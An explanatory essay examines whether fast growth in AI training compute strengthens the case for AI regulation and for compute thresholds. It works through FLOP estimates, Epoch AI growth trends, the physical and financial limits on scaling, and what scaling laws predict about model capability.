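# Does exponential growth in computing power change the case for AI regulation?

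## What computing power has to do with AI regulation

Compute is the computing power used to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, the amount used for notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years. Many people see this growth as a reason to regulate AI quickly. Some governments also set compute thresholds, imposing extra legal duties on developers who train a model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Whether exponential growth supports either policy depends on several steps in the argument, some much weaker than others.

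### Training a model and running it

Most current AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these parameters. A language model receives text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts each next token, and an algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to improve later predictions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides training into two stages. The first, pretraining, consists of simple tasks such as next-word prediction on a massive scale. In the second, post-training, the developer tunes the model to follow instructions and strengthens particular skills, such as coding and reasoning.

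Inference means running the finished model, as happens every time a chatbot replies. A single reply takes very little compute compared with a training run, but popular models produce a very large number of replies, and Sastry and colleagues concluded that most AI compute already went to inference by 2024. Their evidence includes an estimate from Amazon's cloud business that inference made up 90% of its workload.

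Both activities are measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A training run is described by its total FLOP, such as 10^25 (a one followed by 25 zeros), while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. Total compute is the number of chips multiplied by the seconds they run, their peak speed and the share of that peak they actually reach.

### Estimating the size of a training run

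AI companies often don't publish how much compute a model took. Outsiders can still get a fair estimate from the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is training compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. Making a prediction takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to change the parameter takes about four more. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) sets out this estimate, and *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, uses the same reasoning to calculate its compute totals.

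Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

This example is close to Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on over 15 trillion tokens, according to Meta's model card. For a larger model in the same family, with 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25, the same figure Meta's Llama Team reports.

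The formula is rough, though. It leaves out some of the computation that relates the tokens in a passage to one another. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024), which counts operations in more detail, gets totals 12% to 20% higher for three Llama 2 models. Some newer models use only part of their parameters for each token, so N should include only the parameters used. Post-training by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well, requires a separate calculation. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts one pass to generate each attempt, one pass by a reference model and the usual training computation. If the developer trains on every attempt, the total is roughly ten operations per parameter per token instead of six.

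The alternative is to count chips, which can give a noticeably different answer. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow companies to use either method under the EU's AI Act. Meta reports 6.4 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for Llama 3 70B. In its worked examples, the Commission assumes that this chip has a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and runs at 50% utilisation. On those assumptions, the model took about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly double the result above. The most likely explanation is that the chips ran at closer to 28% of their peak. Unlike Meta, an outsider would not know the actual utilisation, which matters because the AI Act's threshold for extra duties, 10^25 FLOP, falls between the two answers.

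The same method can be used to estimate the compute needed for inference. Running the 70-billion-parameter model takes two operations per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer requires about 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP. The training run used as much compute as about 45 billion such answers, a total that a service with 100 million users would reach after 450 answers per user.

### What exponential growth means

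A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it multiplies by g each year, then

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For g = 5 this gives 12 × 0.693 ÷ 1.609, or about 5.2 months. Going the other way, a doubling every six months means two doublings a year, so a factor of four.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in its *Trends in AI* dashboard that the computing power used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Frontier models are those at or near the highest general capability of their time. The estimate has a 90% interval of four to six times a year, a difference that compounds. Over five years, training compute would grow about 1,000-fold at the low end and nearly 7,800-fold at the high end.

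An exponential curve has no point at which it takes off. The point where it seems to bend depends on the chart's scale, so a legislature can't tell from the curve alone that it is time to act.

### The argument from growth to regulation

Spelled out, the case that people usually make runs like this:

1. The compute that developers use to train frontier models grows exponentially.
2. The capability of the models follows compute.
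3. Models with dangerous capabilities will therefore arrive soon.
4. Lawmaking is slow.
5. So governments should act now, perhaps by regulating compute.

The growth of compute is the best-measured part of this question, but the measurements describe the past. Developers have increased training compute by using more chips, using better chips, and training for longer, and none of these can continue at the old pace indefinitely. Epoch AI finds economic reasons against training runs longer than about nine months, which frontier models would reach around 2027 on current trends. It also notes that the leading companies' compute has been growing faster than the world's total supply of AI compute, which can continue only until they hold most of that supply.

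Capability follows compute in one narrow sense. Researchers have found scaling laws, fitted formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute, and the error falls smoothly as compute rises. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend bending, although they noted that it must flatten out eventually. Regulators, however, worry about what models can do, and Meta's Llama Team says existing scaling laws typically forecast next-token error rather than performance on particular benchmarks. If extra compute adds less and less useful ability, there is less reason to regulate quickly. If better algorithms or heavier use of compute at inference make models more capable than their training compute suggests, there is more reason to regulate quickly, but a rule based on training compute covers fewer of the models it was meant to cover.

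The claim that danger will come soon depends on how much capability a given harm requires and how far today's models are from that point, as well as on the growth rate. Even when growth is fast, models may be far from that point, or they may already have passed it. Harm also depends on who gets access to a model and what defences they face. I think this claim is the weakest step in the argument as people usually state it, because no data on computing power bears on it directly.

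Lawmaking is often slow, as the EU's AI Act shows. Under the European Commission's timeline, duties for providers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, the power to fine them began in August 2026, and models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. At a growth rate of five times a year, frontier training compute increases 25-fold over those two years. Governments have quicker tools, but these can be less durable. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Sastry and colleagues note that no publicly known model had reached that level at the time. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

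Even if the argument so far is right, it supports acting now only if early rules would do more good than later ones, which lawmakers could write with better information. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues observe that regulation mostly works by imposing penalties after something has gone wrong, and they think this suits many of the problems AI causes. They would reserve intervening in advance for cases such as harms too large for anyone to pay for afterwards. Someone who accepts this account of compute growth but doubts that AI will cause harms that large can still prefer to wait.

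### Urgency and the choice of target

The last step of the argument contains two conclusions that people often treat as one, though either can be true without the other. The first is that growth in computing power makes regulation more urgent, and the second is that computing power is a good thing to regulate.

If algorithms improved so quickly that a small company could build a dangerous model on modest hardware, regulation would be very urgent, but compute would be a poor target. Some models in narrow fields are already highly capable despite using relatively little compute. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts how proteins fold at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a sixtieth of the 70-billion-parameter example above. AlphaFold 2 is not a weapon, but a rule that covered every model trained with that much compute would include many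 harmless ones.

If growth in computing power stalled, the case for regulating AI quickly would be much weaker. But large AI chips would still be scarce physical objects that a government can count and withhold. Export controls on chips rely on that fact, so they would work much the same way if growth were slow.

Growth in computing power has some effect on whether compute is a good target for regulation, and the effect depends on where the growth comes from. Sastry and colleagues attribute most of it to spending on larger clusters, since the computing power a dollar buys has risen far more slowly than the compute used in training runs. Larger clusters limit frontier training to a few rich companies, which makes it easier to monitor. Cheaper chips make monitoring harder, because more people can afford any given amount of compute.

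### Why compute attracts regulators

Sastry and colleagues give the standard account of why a government might regulate AI through compute. They name four properties.

Compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and facilities of that size need permits and power connections. But finding the building doesn't reveal what runs inside it, and most large data centres also do work unrelated to AI.

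Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds the chips can keep others from using them. A chip that one person is using is also unavailable to everyone else. Ideas are much harder to contain. A published algorithm or a leaked model can spread at almost no cost, and in the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Compute is also quantifiable, since chips come in countable units with known speeds, and its supply chain is concentrated. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, TSMC in Taiwan made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produced.

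Their ratings of compute against the other ingredients of AI, and against the finished model, are as follows.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludability | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

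These are judgements rather than measurements, and several of the people who made them worked at OpenAI, a company that such rules would cover. The comparison still seems broadly right for large training runs. It is much less convincing for inference, because one copy of a trained model may need only a few dozen chips, and a regulator is very unlikely to find every place where someone runs a copy.

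The four properties also concern only what a government is able to do. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, argue for using compute to govern AI, but they also warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench those who already hold power.

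## How fast computing power is growing and what could stop it

Published growth rates for AI computing power range from about 2.5 times to more than 10 times a year. Much of the spread comes from measuring different things, which can grow at different rates for years. A rate may describe the largest training run, the largest cluster of chips in one place, all the AI chips in the world, or all the computing power one company uses, including for experiments and for serving models to customers.

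Epoch AI measures hardware in H100-equivalents, which compare a chip's peak speed with that of Nvidia's H100, so one newer chip can count as two or more. Its latest figures are:

| Quantity | Latest size | Growth | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (Grok 4, 2025) | 5× a year since 2020 | 90% interval of 4–6× |
| Largest data centre | 1.5 million H100-equivalents (November 2026) | 3.3× a year since August 2024 | Roughly 2.3–5.1×, from ten data points |
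| World's AI chips | About 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | About 3× in 2025 | 12 to 16 million probably in operation |
| One company's total (OpenAI) | 1.7 million H100-equivalents (end of 2025) | About 4× a year in 2024 and 2025 | 90% interval of 1.25–2.2 million for the size |

### The largest training run

In *AI and Compute* (2018), OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or more than tenfold a year. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years. The estimate was based on a 300,000-fold rise between AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. OpenAI concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid gains in capability made it critical to start work on safety and misuse at once.

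Growth did not continue at that pace. By OpenAI's figures, AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP to train. Doubling every 3.4 months from October 2017 would have brought the largest run to about 2.6 × 10^31 FLOP by July 2025, when Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, roughly 50,000 times less. OpenAI had warned that cost would eventually limit the trend, but thought it could last several more years. At the time, the hardware for the largest runs cost only single-digit millions of dollars.

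The choice of models also made early growth look faster than it was. Epoch AI leaves out AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master because most of their compute went into simulating games to generate data. Including them makes the trend look steeper before their release and flatter afterwards. Epoch also suggests, without much confidence, that growth slowed because training runs above about 10^22 FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took time to build.

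Later estimates of growth are lower and based on more models. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the computing power used for the most notable models of all kinds has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, doubling every 5.9 months. Epoch's estimate of fivefold growth a year covers only language models that were among the five largest of their time, and implies an increase of about 10,000-fold since 2020.

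The fivefold annual growth rate is a measurement up to early 2025 and mostly an extrapolation after that. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (May 2026) noted that data on closed frontier models were limited after early 2025. In July 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch knew of, and no independent estimate seems to be public for any closed frontier model released in 2026. If the largest run kept growing fivefold a year from Grok 4, it would have reached about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by November 2026, but nobody outside the companies can check whether it did.

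### Where the fivefold growth comes from

Training compute is the money spent per month of training, multiplied by the operations each dollar buys and the number of months. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of frontier training runs rises 3.5 times a year. Part of that rise comes from longer runs, which Epoch AI finds have lengthened by 1.4 times a year. Spending per month therefore grows by 3.5 ÷ 1.4, or 2.5 times. For chips, Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar has risen 1.49 times a year since 2023, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. Together:

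2.5 (spending per month) × 1.49 (performance per dollar) × 1.4 (length of run) ≈ 5.2

The product matches the measured fivefold rate more closely than such rough data can justify. The chip figure starts in 2023, while the others start in 2020. It also uses peak speeds and purchase prices, but developers often rent chips and never reach peak speed. Using an older Epoch figure of 1.35 for chips would lower the product to 4.7. The cost figure also depends on the period measured. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) found that costs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1.

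On a logarithmic scale, where the shares add up, higher spending accounts for about 55% of the growth, better chips for 24% and longer training runs for 20%. Epoch attributes more to run length, about a third of the growth since 2018, but spending is the largest factor in both estimates. Chip improvement has also been uneven. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation.

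Longer runs are the first of the three sources likely to give out. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. Starting earlier allows more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, a run of length T achieves something proportional to

T × e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch's central estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.40. The best length is then 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months.

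This is the basis for Epoch's limit of about nine months, with an interval of 6 to 14 months. Epoch's central estimate is that frontier training runs will reach that limit in May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If runs then stop getting longer, the multiplication above gives compute growth of 3.7 times a year instead of 5.2, and the doubling time rises from about five months to a little over six. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

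### Why the largest run grows unevenly

Only a few companies train models at this scale, so one company's change of plan can interrupt the trend. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February. New post-training methods for reasoning were bringing larger gains per dollar than further pretraining, and OpenAI could apply them sooner to a smaller model. Using them at GPT-4.5's size would have taken more time and experiments, while competitors were releasing models of their own. Epoch expected GPT-6 to need more compute again. OpenAI has not published the totals, so this is an outsider's reconstruction, but it explains how the largest training run can stop growing even while a company's hardware multiplies.

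OpenAI also had enough chips by then for much larger runs. A million H100-equivalents running for three months at 30% of peak speed perform about 2.3 × 10^27 operations, more than four times the estimate for Grok 4. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. The size of its runs depended on what else it wanted to use those chips for.

### Where companies use their compute

OpenAI is the only leading developer that has directly disclosed its computing capacity over time. Measured in electrical power, that capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures into a 17-fold rise in computing power over two years. In 2025 OpenAI divided its computing power about evenly between serving customers and research and development, which includes training.

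Only a small part of the R&D half goes into final training runs, which produce the released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the share at 9.6% for OpenAI in 2024, or about $500 million out of $5 billion. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public. The rest of the R&D spending pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never release. If OpenAI's ratio stayed the same in 2025, its final runs took about a twentieth of its total compute.

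These are shares of spending, and the error bars are wide. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, so the final runs' share of operations is probably higher. Even so, the gap is large enough that a company can increase its largest run severalfold without buying any chips, by moving some over from experiments. It can also double its hardware without enlarging its largest run. Since most of the money goes into finding out what works, Denain and Wu point out that a competitor who learns the answer could replicate the result for a fraction of the original cost.

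### Clusters and the world's supply of chips

The computing capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months, from 100,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 1 in September 2024 to 1.5 million at Colossus 2 in November 2026. Both belong to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). A data centre isn't necessarily one training cluster, because its owner may divide it among many jobs or rent it out. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Two sites of about 3.5 million H100-equivalents would then bring the largest site's capacity back to the trend by early 2028. A plateau in mid-2027 might therefore be mistaken for the end of growth while the next sites were still under construction.

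Growth in the world's total supply of AI computing power has slowed. The capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a gap between chip generations.

When growth in chip sales slows, growth in the total stock of chips slows later. After sales have grown very fast, the existing stock is small compared with each year's additions, so it keeps growing faster than sales for a while. This is how the stock could triple in 2025 when sales growth was already lower. The stock's growth should slow towards 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a November 2026 figure of 2.6 times a year, which is consistent with this.

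Leading developers' computing power has grown faster than the world total because their share of it has risen. Epoch AI's central estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 38% of the roughly 16 million in operation. In an example from Epoch, the top two companies start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. They reach 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five, which leaves little room for their share to keep rising.

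### Capital and electricity

Most of the other limits depend on money, because it can buy power plants and chip factories given enough time. The largest cloud companies spent $156.1 billion on capital projects in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which forecasts over $1 trillion in 2027. Their spending has been rising about 70% a year, and each dollar buys 49% more computing power each year. Together, these rates multiply to 2.5 times a year, the same as the growth in new chip capacity. If spending levelled off, new capacity would grow only about as fast as chips improve.

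The 70% pace is getting harder to sustain. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June 2026 projection that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of that year. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or use savings to cover the difference.

So far, lenders have been willing to finance large computing projects. Anthropic announced plans for $50 billion of computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its annualised revenue was below $9 billion, and Epoch AI has traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project. Investors arranged much of that debt before Anthropic's revenue surged in early 2026. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That seems right for projects of this size, but these lenders benefited from the surge in revenue. The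 next projects are several times larger, and it is unknown how lenders would respond to a year of disappointing revenue.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* attributes only 2% to 6% of training costs to energy, so developers can pay well above the normal price for electricity without adding much to the total. The difficulty is getting enough power to one place quickly. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, and the largest now approach that size. OpenAI forecasts that its capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts by the end of the year, its power use will have grown 2.5-fold a year from 2025, down from threefold a year before that. Because chips are becoming more efficient, computing power grows faster than power use, so even at this slower rate, its computing power would probably more than triple each year.

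### Chips, data and delays

Factories make AI chips by joining processors to stacks of high-bandwidth memory, a step called advanced packaging. In 2025 packaging and memory were in short supply, not processors, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Memory's share of the cost of AI chip components has risen from 52% in early 2024 to 63%. The hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. Supply can still increase in bursts. Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

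Serving customers also takes chips that could be used for training. Epoch estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve them is growing only three- to fourfold. A developer short of chips has to choose between serving more customers now and training a larger model for later.

Data is the most uncertain limit. *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, estimated that developers would have between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion tokens' worth of text, images, video and other material by 2030. That would support training runs from 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP, a range too wide to be much help in predicting when data would limit training. Reinforcement learning has since made training compute less dependent on data, because a model that learns from its own attempts can use large amounts of compute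 without any new human text. It still needs tasks whose answers a program or another model can judge.

Communication delays between chips limit the size of training runs, and spending more can't easily raise that limit. Training proceeds in steps, and in each step the data must pass through the model's layers in order while the chips exchange results. Adding chips reduces the calculation each one does, but signals still take time to travel between them. Developers can keep the chips busy by processing more data per step, but eventually larger steps stop improving the model much faster, and extra chips mostly sit idle. Sevilla and colleagues put this limit somewhere between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, thousands of times the compute used to train Grok 4, so it is unlikely to constrain training this decade. Developers have linked several sites into one cluster for runs smaller than frontier runs,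 but this is still uncommon.

### Two forecasts from 2024

Sevilla and colleagues concluded that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, would probably be feasible by 2030. They expected electricity and chip supply to be the tightest limits, and they assumed that training compute would keep growing fourfold each year. Growth at that rate from GPT-4's estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP in March 2023 gives 5 × 10^26 by July 2025, which is Epoch's estimate for Grok 4.

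Hardware has also grown roughly in line with the study's projections. In its central case, about 100 million H100-equivalents would be available for a single training run in 2030. At recent growth rates, the world's total stock will pass 100 million during 2027, although one company could use only part of it. The study also projected single data center sites of one to five gigawatts by 2030, and the largest sites were already near the bottom of that range in 2026.

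*Future-Proofing Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), was more cautious about dates. It projected that frontier models could use 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute by the late 2020s or early 2030s. It assumed that training compute for the largest models doubles every seven months, which means it grows about 3.3 times a year. Grok 4 already used 25 times GPT-4's compute, so reaching 1,000 times would take another 40-fold increase. The largest training run would reach that level by late 2027 if compute grows fivefold a year, and by mid-2029, still within CNAS's range, if it grows only 2.5-fold a year.

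Both forecasts look good so far, but the test rests largely on one run from 2025.

### Four more years of fivefold growth

If the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year for four years from Grok 4, the largest run in mid-2029 would use 625 (5^4) times as much, or 3.1 × 10^29 FLOP.

At 30% of peak speed, a three-month training run of Grok 4's size needs about 217,000 H100-equivalents. At $2 per chip-hour, near the middle of the range Denain and Wu use, it costs a little under $1 billion. If chips keep improving at 49% a year, each dollar buys 4.9 times as much computing power after four years. A run with 625 times as much computing power would then cost about 127 times as much (625 ÷ 4.9), or roughly $120 billion. Using the ends of Epoch's interval for chip progress, the cost could be from about $80 billion to $170 billion.

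If the training run lasts nine months instead of three, the cluster needs to be 208 times as powerful instead of 625. It would then have about 45 million H100-equivalents, which is thirty times the size of Colossus 2 and more than twice the total for all AI chips sold by the end of 2025.

OpenAI's disclosures show how much power this would take. At the end of 2024 it used about 1.55 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, counting the power used by the rest of the data centre, and its fleet was becoming about a third more efficient each year. Four more years at that rate would make the hardware about three times as efficient. The cluster would then draw about 22 gigawatts, nearly twelve times OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, so one large enough for this cluster would cost around $850 billion.

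This is physically conceivable, since the industry as a whole might well have that much capacity by 2029, spread over many sites. Paying for it would be much harder. If the final run were still only a tenth of R&D compute spending, as at OpenAI in 2024, the developer would need an R&D compute budget of about $1.2 trillion, more than the world's AI capital spending in 2026. Developers would have to devote a far larger share of their compute to final runs, or earn far more from AI than they do now.

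Epoch says on its dashboard that the trends appear set to continue through 2030, but in its analysis of company compute it finds that quadrupling each year will become unsustainable within a few years unless AI greatly accelerates economic growth. The second view is more convincing given the arithmetic above, so forecasts of AI capability that assume fivefold annual growth to 2030 should allow for a slowdown. Even if the largest training run grew only 2.5-fold a year, it would be 39 times Grok 4's size by mid-2029, at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

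## What more training compute buys

Scaling laws let researchers predict fairly well how far a model's prediction error will fall with more training compute. It is much harder to predict how much useful ability the model will gain as a result.

### The original scaling laws

At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its prediction error, called the loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 7.4 (e²) equally likely tokens.

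Kaplan and colleagues measured the loss of models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. They found that it follows a power law, so multiplying compute by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor:

L ∝ C^(−0.050)

Here L is the loss and C is the training compute, split in the best way between a larger model and more training. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4%. The network's depth and width made little difference when its total size stayed the same.

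Kaplan and colleagues also estimated where their law had to fail. They recommended spending most extra compute on larger models and little on more data, but beyond about 9 × 10^23 FLOP, the law predicts a lower loss than so little data could support. That estimate is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. GPT-4 used more than 20 times the estimated amount, but by then developers were dividing compute between model size and data differently.

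That recipe came from DeepMind, where Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. Kaplan and colleagues had underestimated the value of data, partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule (the plan for making smaller adjustments to the model as training goes on) for runs of every length. To test the recipe, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times the parameters and about a fifth of the data. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, over seven points more than Gopher.

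### How the error falls

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted this formula to their results:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from limited training data. These two terms are the reducible error, the only part of the loss that more compute can remove. The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

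The formula also gives the best way to spend a fixed amount of compute. Since C ≈ 6ND, a larger model leaves less compute for data. Replacing D with C/(6N) and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the condition for the lowest loss:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

It follows that N should grow as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Putting these back into the formula shows that both error terms shrink at the same rate:

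reducible error ∝ C^(−αβ/(α+β))

With the published constants, the exponent is 0.34 × 0.28 ÷ 0.62, or about 0.154. Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible error by about 30% (10^(−0.154) ≈ 0.70). Halving the reducible error takes about 90 times the compute (2^(1/0.154) ≈ 90).

The published constants were somewhat off. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a chart in DeepMind's paper and refitted the formula. They found that DeepMind's fitting program had stopped too early, which the original team confirmed, and that rounding had made the constants worse. The new fit has E = 1.82, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, ten times the compute cuts the reducible error by 34%, and halving that error takes about 49 times the compute. The new constants are more believable because they imply about 20 training tokens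 per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, while the old ones imply about 70.

Under the new formula, Chinchilla's loss is about 1.97, and more compute could remove at most 0.16 of that. Ten times the compute would lower the loss to 1.92, a fall of less than 3%. The model's uncertainty about the next token would fall from the equivalent of choosing among about 7.2 equally likely tokens to 6.8, and no amount of compute could bring it below 6.2.

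If compute grows fivefold a year, the reducible error falls by 22% to 25% a year, depending on the constants used, and halves in about two and a half years. If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, the error falls by 13% to 15% a year and takes more than four years to halve. These figures cover only pretraining and assume that data quality and training methods stay the same. They also rely on extrapolating a formula far beyond the small models it was fitted to. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight curve in their own results, so results from small models don't perfectly predict those of large ones.

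### From loss to test scores

Most methods for predicting test scores work in two stages. Researchers first train a series of small models and fit a curve that relates compute to loss on the correct answers. They then fit an S-shaped curve that relates this loss to the share of questions the model gets right. Meta forecast Llama 3's scores this way. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a version of the method that needs only about 1% as much compute as the model whose score it predicts.

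The method works well on some tests and badly on others. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tests from an earlier study and finds smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, or followed no clear trend. Small changes in the setup also affected the trend. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, improved smoothly in one group's experiments but rose and fell in another's, although both groups had trained models on the same text. One difference between the experiments was the number of answer choices.

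Lourie and colleagues counted a test as predictable only if scores fit a simple curve closely, so the 39% leaves out tests on which larger models do better but the improvement is sudden. Some other tests may have shown no trend only because the models compared were too similar.

Another approach leaves out loss altogether. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue that predicting in two stages compounds the errors of each. They fitted accuracy directly to training compute:

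−ln Q = k/C^γ

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and k and γ are constants fitted separately for each test. Across twelve benchmarks, predictions for models larger than those in the fit were off by about two percentage points on average. This is a good result, but the larger models used at most 6.7 times the compute of the biggest ones in the fit, which is about 14 months of growth at fivefold a year. The largest runs also used less than one ten-thousandth of Grok 4's training compute, and the main formula assumes a fixed ratio of data to model size.

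The training data has to stay the same too. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that loss is a good guide to ability when models share the same pretraining data, even if they differ in size and design. But developers often improve their data from one model to the next. A regulator comparing two companies' models could not safely conclude that the one with the lower loss was more capable.

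Released models have also been through post-training, which can raise scores a great deal. To allow for this, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used results from about 7,000 models to estimate the best scores developers typically get from a given amount of pretraining compute. This ceiling is the score that 98% of models with that much compute don't exceed. At 10^24 FLOP, it was 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on difficult competition mathematics.

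Zhang and colleagues found that the ceiling on scores for a given amount of compute barely moved from one generation of models to the next on four of their six tests, but kept rising in mathematics. Models straight out of pretraining were already close to the ceiling on tests of knowledge, but well below it in mathematics and instruction-following. Pretraining compute therefore seems a better guide to what a model knows than to how well it reasons. When the researchers predicted the ceiling for later models, taking compute into account reduced their measure of forecast error by only about a fifth, compared with using a single ceiling for models of every size.

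### The scaling paradox

AI has improved quickly over time but slowly relative to the resources developers put into it, a contrast the philosopher Toby Ord describes in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). By Kaplan's law, halving the loss takes about a million times (2^20) as much compute. Ord finds a similar pattern in OpenAI's results for o1, an early reasoning model. Each equal gain in its accuracy on a difficult school mathematics contest required multiplying compute by the same factor. In computer science, needing exponentially more resources for steady gains is usually a sign of a brute-force method. Ord concludes that the scaling laws are evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

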